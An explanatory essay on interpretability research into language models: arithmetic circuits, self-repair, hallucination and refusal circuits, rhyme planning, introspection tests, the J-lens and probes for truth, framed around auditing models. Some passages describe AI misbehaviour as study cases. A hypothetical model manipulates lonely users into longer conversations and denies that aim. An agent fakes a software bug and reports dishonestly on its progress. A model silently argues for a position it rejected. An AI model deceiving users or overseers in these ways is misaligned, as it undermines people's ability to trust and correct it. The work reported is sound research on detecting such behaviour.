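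To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced its activation for the first number with a helix for a different number. This raised the score of the new answer by 7.21. Copying in the whole activation for the different number raised it by 8.34, and a general-purpose summary of that activation, with as many dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13. Attention heads in GPT-J carry the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

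Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not find out how the middle layers build the helix for the sum. That step matters most because the pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle and can produce a circular representation of the answer. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the helix than for the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the models use. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

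In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for arithmetic, and that most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180. Another rule applies because the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the model answers 158 because the rules together raise that answer's score the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

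Researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that type applied to, and by less on other problems. A shortage of rules did not explain the model's mistakes, because problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support.

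The 91% figure depends on which rules the researchers thought of, and on counting a match when a neuron's pattern overlapped with a rule by more than 60%. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they may have imposed human categories on the neurons. One could also describe a sound algorithm as a set of partial rules by looking at its parts one by one.

Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 through features instead of neurons. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the output. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one path estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for sums near 92. Another path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Asked how it did this, Claude describes carrying the one.)

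The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude has memorised this part of the addition table, as many people have, but it can also apply it to text that contains no explicit arithmetic.

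### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studying models at different levels. A neuron that responds to one part of the circle for 10 will be active when the sum has a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues will see it as following a rule about last digits. They will see a neuron that responds to part of the line, or of the circle for 100, as following a rule about a range, such as 150 to 180. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. So the helix may describe how a model stores numbers, the partial rules what single neurons do with them, and Claude's two paths what larger groups of neurons do together.

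Researchers still disagree about whether the partial rules form one general method. Overall accuracy does not settle this, because either a noisy clock or a good collection of rules could produce GPT-J's 80.5% on these sums or Llama-3.1-8B's 98.0%. Evidence of how the middle layers produce the sum would be the most useful, because a clock would have to multiply cosines and sines there.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that exact calculation and heuristics can coexist in the same model, and its methods could not rule out exact calculation. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified account of how these models do arithmetic is still an open problem.

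### Carrying 1.51

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that models processing one digit at a time might work differently from models that treat "226" as a single unit. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, as it added three 10-digit numbers and wrote the answer digit by digit. The model's process looks partly like the method taught in school.

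A person adding on paper starts on the right, and so already knows the carry when they reach each column. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the carry from columns whose answers it has not yet written. Take 123 + 392 + 136, which is 651. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and the model needs a carry of 1 to write 6. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" from the totals of the columns further right:

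Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. A person adding three numbers on paper would carry only 0, 1 or 2. But Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations change smoothly with Φ, so the activations for Φ = 0.9 are closer to those for a carry of 1 than the activations for Φ = 0.1 are.

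They suggest that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down to get the carry. If Φ is 0.98 and the estimate comes out as 1.01, the model will carry 1 instead of 0 and write a digit that is one too high. This would explain why language models so often get a single digit of a sum wrong by one, and why Wen and colleagues found most errors where Φ was close to a whole number. Simple probes could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one. A method that compared the column total with the estimated carry corrected many of the mistakes.

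Most of this analysis concerns the model's last layer, where the digit is nearly determined, so it reveals less about how the earlier layers estimate the carry. The random error is also an assumption that fits the pattern of mistakes, and nobody has found its source. Still, the result makes it less likely that all language models add in the same way. Qwen3-4B uses column totals and carries, as in the method taught in school, but it represents the carry as a whole number only late in the calculation.

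### Parts that compensate for one another

Switching off one kind of arithmetic rule leaves the others in place, so unsurprisingly the model still gets many sums right. In other experiments, the remaining parts changed what they did. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off an attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer had a larger effect on the output and partly made up for the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup heads" that behaved similarly. The researchers behind it suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it. The compensation is puzzling because the model never runs with a layer missing in normal use.

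Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found two mechanisms of self-repair that don't require backup heads to detect that another head is missing. One is a rescaling step just before the output, which adjusts the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose that one head contributes 3 units in one direction and the rest of the model contributes 4 units at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so rescaling to a length of 1 turns the 4 into 0.8. Without the head, the total length is 4, and rescaling turns the 4 into 1. The rest of the model now has more influence, although its contribution before rescaling is unchanged.

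The other mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of what a head has written. If a head raises an answer's score by 10 and these neurons lower it by 4, the net effect is 6. Switching off the head removes its 10, but the neurons then have nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 6. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied greatly between prompts. They say it is still unclear why self-repair occurs at all.

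Self-repair means that a simple ablation can make an important part look unimportant. Researchers therefore often measure a part's direct effect on the output separately from its total effect, which includes how later parts respond. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for GPT-J's attention heads. An auditor who switched off a suspected "deception" head and saw little change would need to measure the head's direct effect separately before concluding that it did not contribute.

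*The Hydra Effect* also raises a problem for labelling neurons. Neurons that cancel the contributions of other parts of the model are responding to the model's own calculation, so they may have no clear meaning in terms of the text.

### Ignorance as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the Assistant something. If the question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features and Claude answers. If the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and Claude says it cannot find any record of such a person. This is nearly the reverse of how people usually imagine a person answering a question, which is to search their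 memory and say "I don't know" if nothing comes up.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. This agrees with the earlier paper *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which found features for known and unknown names and showed that they affect whether a model answers. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

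The circuit may explain some of Claude's false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to answer. When asked the same question about Anthropic's Josh Batson, who is less famous, Claude answered that it did not know.

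Claude confidently named the wrong paper because recognising a name had turned off its refusal, and it then produced a plausible title. Lying or misremembering might explain the same mistake in a person, but neither describes this process well. The closest human parallel is that people sometimes mistake familiarity for knowledge. An auditor who assumed that Claude was trying to deceive would look for a motive and might never test how it responds to half-familiar names.

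### Steps that a person would recognise

Some steps in the same research are much more familiar. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to activate features that lead it to say "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tests this by replacing the Texas features with features for other places. After the swap to California, Claude gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%, and after the swap to Georgia it gave "Atlanta" 78%. The swap to the Byzantine Empire led it to give "Constantinople" 93%, though the researchers had to activate those features more strongly. Claude could not have given these answers by simply associating Dallas with Austin.

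The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin", alongside the route through Texas. Beckmann and Queloz's picture of parallel mechanisms therefore applies even here, where one of the mechanisms is an ordinary inference.

The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

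The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for an unrelated word, such as "green", and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is one of the closest matches to a human intention in the research on circuits, because Claude represents a target word and writes the rest of the line to reach it.

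Later work shows that the result depends on the model and on what counts as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents the future word early and this representation influences the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activation changes that rhyme. These distinctions matter because a model that improvised would also need to represent the sound it has to match.

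In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers could change the rhyme in every open model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line. Only some models, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, also responded at the line break, where Claude's planning features had appeared. The evidence was more consistent for the simpler task of choosing between "a" and "an", where all 23 models tested took the coming answer into account. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 14B begins the second line of a couplet with little planning, and features for the approaching end of the line activate about halfway through. This is closer to the improvisation Anthropic's researchers had expected.

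When Claude wrote poems, researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Claude may have improvised the rest, or the attribution graphs may have missed the relevant features. These graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. A graph is easiest to follow when researchers can name its features, so familiar steps may be over-represented in these cases. The cases show that models sometimes reason in recognisable steps, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

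### Strange procedures and strange minds

The clock and the helix alone do not show that a model has an alien mind. The usual comparison sets what a network's parts do against what a person writes on paper, and these are different levels of description. People who know that 9 + 7 is 16 cannot report what their brain cells did to produce the answer. Anthropic makes the same point about its own research, noting that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how the brain works. It is fairer to compare a person's written sum with the working that a model writes out before its answer.

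The procedures may also be less strange than they sound. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is a kind of helix, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two digits repeat every 100. A car's mechanical odometer works this way, with wheels that turn at different speeds. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, the network that adds modulo 113 counts as having grasped a principle, because it computes all 12,769 sums with one compact method.

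As with Alice, someone can predict Claude's answers from its supposed beliefs without knowing its procedures. But the procedure matters when it leads to errors a person would not make. Someone who can reliably add long lists of numbers has no special trouble when the columns to the right come to just under 1,000, but Wen and colleagues' account predicts that Qwen3-4B will. An auditor who knows about the estimated carry can test those sums, and one who knows about the name-recognition circuit can ask about famous people whose work the model does not know well.

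Parallel procedures cause more trouble for an auditor who is looking for an aim. Suppose a model tends to keep its users talking, and the auditor finds a chain of features that leads from "this user is lonely" to "ask another question". The chain may be real but only one of the routes to that question, like the one through Texas. A direct association between certain phrases and a follow-up question could produce the same reply, with no step that resembles a desire. The auditor would have to block the chain, allow for self-repair, and check whether the model still prolonged conversations with users who had used none of those phrases.

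## Can a model report how it reached an answer?

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, but its circuits had used two parallel paths. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by whatever method gave the right answer, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

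This is a problem for an auditor who hopes to learn a model's goals by asking it. Claude's account of how it did addition was wrong, even though it had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about that.

### People also invent reasons

Humans make the same kind of mistake. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they said they had chosen based on quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other. Many did not notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

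Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare Claude's account of its addition with human introspection. Cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache hold that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who adds two numbers on paper can truthfully report carrying the one, but someone who knows the answer by heart might wrongly describe the same method if pressed. So one wrong report about addition does not show that models can never report on themselves. Like people, they might be able to report some states and not others.

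### Planting a thought

Conversation alone cannot show which states a model can report, because models are trained on many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, for example, but may only be repeating a fact it learned in training. The model must also not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must have registered the state internally before describing it, and a tendency to produce a particular word is not enough to meet this condition.

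Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by adding patterns that represent concepts to Claude's activations. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before Claude replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to the residual stream, and asked what it detected. To succeed, Claude had to say it noticed something before naming the concept, and then name it correctly.

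Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Two controls make simpler explanations less likely. The first tested whether injections made Claude say "yes" to everything, and they did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The second tested whether Claude claimed to notice a thought just so it could talk about the injected concept. When Lindsey's prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of trials.

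Claude's ability to notice an injected concept depends heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, Claude may invent much of its description. For example, it said that one injected thought stood out "unnaturally", but the experiment can't confirm that.

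Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations from before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant to, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to check a record of what it was about to say, which is a real form of access to its earlier states. When that record was false, Claude made up an explanation to fit it, much as the people with the swapped photographs made up reasons for choices they had not made.

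Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the test on large open models, which often detected that something was wrong without being able to identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate detection with no false alarms, and detection was strongest when the model was acting as the trained assistant. The mechanism resembles Claude's response to unfamiliar names. Some features favour the answer "No" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. The lack of false alarms may therefore partly reflect a strong bias towards answering "No".

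Training can improve a model's ability to report injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to do this and then correctly named a concept, "volcano", that had never come up in its training. But a model that always detected injected concepts might still be unable to explain its answers, because it would have to report which of its own states had led to them.

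### How the J-lens works

In July 2026, Gurnee, who also worked on the line-length study, and other Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the internal states that Claude can put into words, then tested what else those states do.

Their method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Let h be the residual stream at one word position, partway through the model. Changing h slightly also changes the residual stream in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. The effect is roughly the change in h multiplied by a table of numbers called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final layer changes as one number in h changes.

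The Jacobian is different for every prompt. A state that stands for spiders might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" in a question about homes. To find what the state disposes the model to say in general, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian for each layer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and prompts

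They can then translate any activation from that layer into words:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here Jh estimates what h would contribute to the final layer in an average context, and "norm" adjusts it to a standard size. W_U is the model's own table for turning the final layer into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that h makes the model more likely to output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J. It works well in the last few layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones, where the model stores information in a different form.

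The J-lens also gives each token a direction in activation space, and researchers can use these directions to edit the model's state. To swap "soccer" for "rugby", they measure how much of the activation lies along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. The J-space is the part of an activation that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce.

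The experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, draw on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. In this theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can use. Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties of such a workspace: report, control, reasoning, flexible use and selectivity. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

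### Report and control

To test self-report, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the J-lens. When they swapped it for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby". They also repeated Lindsey's test by injecting J-lens directions while Claude read the question, and Claude named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", Claude said the word only when reporting what it had detected, not throughout its reply.

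Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that much of this follows from how the J-lens works, since it picks out states by their effect on what the model says. A comparison with other patterns that represent the same concept is more informative. They used Lindsey's method to find the pattern for a concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part had only 6–7% of the variance but affected what Claude reported far more than the remainder did.

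The second property is that Claude can partly control these representations on request. Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". It copied the sentence normally, but "orange" was at the top of the J-lens in several layers. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. People have a similar difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

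When Claude failed to keep a concept out of the J-lens, the word "damn" often appeared there too. With one set of prompts, it appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. Claude might have noticed its own failure, or the instruction itself might have produced the word. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

### Reasoning with unspoken words

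The third property matters most for the question of how a model reached an answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal first. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

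The layers where swapping the intermediate word ("spider") worked best came before those where swapping the answer ("8") did, which suggests that Claude identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", which would mean that swapping the animal changes the answer directly.

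The researchers also split the patterns for intermediate concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The table shows the results alongside those for report. A swap counted as successful for report if the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers, and for reasoning only if the new answer was the most likely.

| What the researchers swapped | Report | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
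| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the pattern | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. This is good evidence that Claude's silent reasoning on these questions uses the same states as its reports.

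For the fourth property, flexible use, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in several questions. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent, so these calculations all used the same representation of the country. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-lens before the swap, so either Claude was working outside the J-space or the J-lens had the wrong direction for the concept.

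Shared representations need many connections. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do. Some attention heads specialise in carrying J-space content from one word position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, Claude reported injected thoughts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

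### Most processing does not use the J-space

The fifth property is selectivity. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

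Line length is an even clearer case. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke its lines. The model had the count in both cases, but used the J-space only when it had to report the count or do something unusual with it.

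The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations but, as with autoencoders, variance is a poor measure of importance. A better test is to suppress the J-space and see what Claude can still do. To do this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words that Claude was about to say.

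Claude still wrote fluently. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the strongest version of the treatment. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

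Suppression also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, though still coherent. It did the same to Claude's descriptions of the feelings of a person waiting for bad news, so the J-space seems to support this kind of language in general. The result is therefore weak evidence that Claude's descriptions of its own experience report anything real.

### What the J-lens misses

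The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to one token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a researcher has to realise that the two belong together. The J-lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" might look the same, and it falls well short of Chalmers's thought log. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because the J-lens fails there or because those layers contain nothing Claude could report.

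The J-lens's results also depend on the model's vocabulary. Neel Nanda and colleagues built a J-lens for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". In a review included in the commentary, Nanda reports that these tokens appeared when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry out of context. Steering against them made Qwen more likely to miss a pun. A model with only English tokens might have the same state, but the J-lens would have no single token for it.

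The comparison with the brain also has limits. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on recurrence, in which signals loop back to earlier areas and keep a thought going. A language model has no such loops while it computes a token, though it can write a word and then read it back. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference. They add that Claude has no body and that a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. They still call the discovery a landmark because it gives them a working system for testing their theory.

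Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. In response, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude mixtures of two country names. In early layers, its activations changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about the layer where the J-space begins to carry content, they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot for a workspace, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. But many of the 25 are near-synonyms, and when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any time.

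Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims about Claude. The weakest is that Claude has a set of states it can report and reason with, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these states form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. They think the evidence for this is suggestive. The strongest claim, which they consider unproven, is that the stream is a global workspace, which would also require specialised modules for it to connect. They point out that the J-lens selects states with large effects on later words, which makes it less surprising that these states are influential.

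In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a harsher version of this objection. He argues that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it does not explain why suppressing these states ruins two-step reasoning and barely affects performance on multiple-choice questions.

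Nanda has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain, but is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. When Nanda tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen, the results were mixed. Swaps affected reports only weakly, control on request worked moderately well, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these two failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

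The most worrying result is that, on two-step questions in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. One would expect this if "France" and "Paris" shared a general direction for Frenchness, so that changing one also changed the other. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and finds Anthropic's evidence against this explanation convincing for Claude. For now, the case that silent reasoning depends on the J-space is much stronger for Claude than for language models in general.

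### A small reportable set

If these results hold up, they suggest that both the misfit-is-real view and the higher-level view need revising. A small set of Claude's states behaves somewhat like thoughts in the everyday sense. Claude can report them, call them up on request and draw conclusions from them. The processing beneath them, including the curves that track line length and the two paths for addition, does not behave this way. Dehaene and Naccache draw a similar division for people.

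It also gives a more precise account of what a model can report. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The model should therefore be able to report truthfully that it passed through 21 and 42. It should be much worse at reporting how it added 4 and 17, because that step probably happens outside the J-space. If asked, it would have to describe the method taught in school instead.

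If a model uses the same internal states to speak and to reason, training it to say different things should also change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty and other principles when interrupted during tasks. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had faked a software bug and had to write a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model had no effect. Nanda notes that other theories of how models work might also have predicted that the training would help. The removal result is more specific because it links most of the improvement to states that Claude could put into words.

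The J-space exists before a model learns to be an assistant, but later training gives it the Assistant's point of view. In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. As the trained model reads this, the J-lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous". Before that training, it shows words about pain at the same point. This fits the idea that everyday mental terms apply best to the Assistant. But it also suggests that the reportable states do not depend on the Assistant, so a model could have them without any settled character.

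A model may also fail to report a state it could report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made it begin a reply by choosing the one it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the forced choice without objecting. An auditor reading only the reply would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model preferred.

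An auditor who suspects that a model aims to keep its users talking can use the J-lens to check what the model says about itself. If "engagement" or "lonely" appears as the model decides to ask another question, a swap can test whether the word affects the decision. But if training has rewarded follow-up questions often enough, asking them may have become as automatic as breaking lines, with no word for the aim in the J-space. The model might then deny the aim, as the shoppers denied that position had mattered. In the line-length experiment, asking Claude about the count brought it into the J-space, so the auditor could try asking the model why it keeps asking questions and reading the J-lens while it prepares its answer.

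## Does a model keep one record of what it takes to be true?

The J-lens can show that "spider" plays a part in Claude's silent reasoning, but it does not show what Claude takes to be true about spiders. We usually assume that one belief lies behind many of a person's behaviours. If Alice believes that the office network is down, she will say so when asked, correct a colleague who thinks it is working, and send her e-mail from somewhere else. An auditor would like to find a single record that a model uses in the same way to state facts, check other people's statements and choose what to do. The auditor could then catch a lie by comparing the model's statement with the record. If Batson is right to compare a model to a book, there may be no such record.

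### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers call it a belief.

- Accuracy: the state should usually match the facts on questions the model ought to know about, such as which country Paris is in. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a record full of errors could not do that.
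- Coherence: a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and should treat two wordings of the same claim alike. It should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it works out what to write.

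All four criteria are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. They want uniformity mainly for a practical reason. Researchers can train a probe only on settled questions, but they want to use it to find out what a model believes about unsettled ones, and that will work only if the model represents truth in the same way throughout. They leave open whether a model's beliefs must also last, as a person's belief that kangaroos are marsupials does.

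### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this.

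Another early method used coherence instead of labels, searching for a pattern that gave a statement and its negation opposite values. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties other than truth also meet this condition. One is being believed by most Westerners, since people who believe a statement generally reject its negation.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for the failure on negations in 2024. They argued that a model represents truth along two directions at once:

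activation ≈ τt_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, works the same way for both kinds of sentence, while the polarity direction, t_P, reverses for negated ones.

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will use the direction that separates the true ones from the false ones, which is t_G + t_P, or (1, 1). Its score for a sentence is the dot product of this direction and the activation.

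| Sentence | τ | p | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The probe classifies affirmative sentences perfectly but is useless on negated ones, even though the activations contain the information needed to classify them. Training the probe on both kinds of sentence solves the problem, because the contributions from t_P cancel and leave t_G.

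More generally, the probe's score for a true negated sentence is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so if t_P is longer than t_G, the probe will rank false negated sentences above true ones. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found this in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences ranked a true statement above a false one 98.1% of the time when both were affirmative, but only 7.9% of the time when both were negated. The general direction ranked the negated statements correctly 95.4% of the time.

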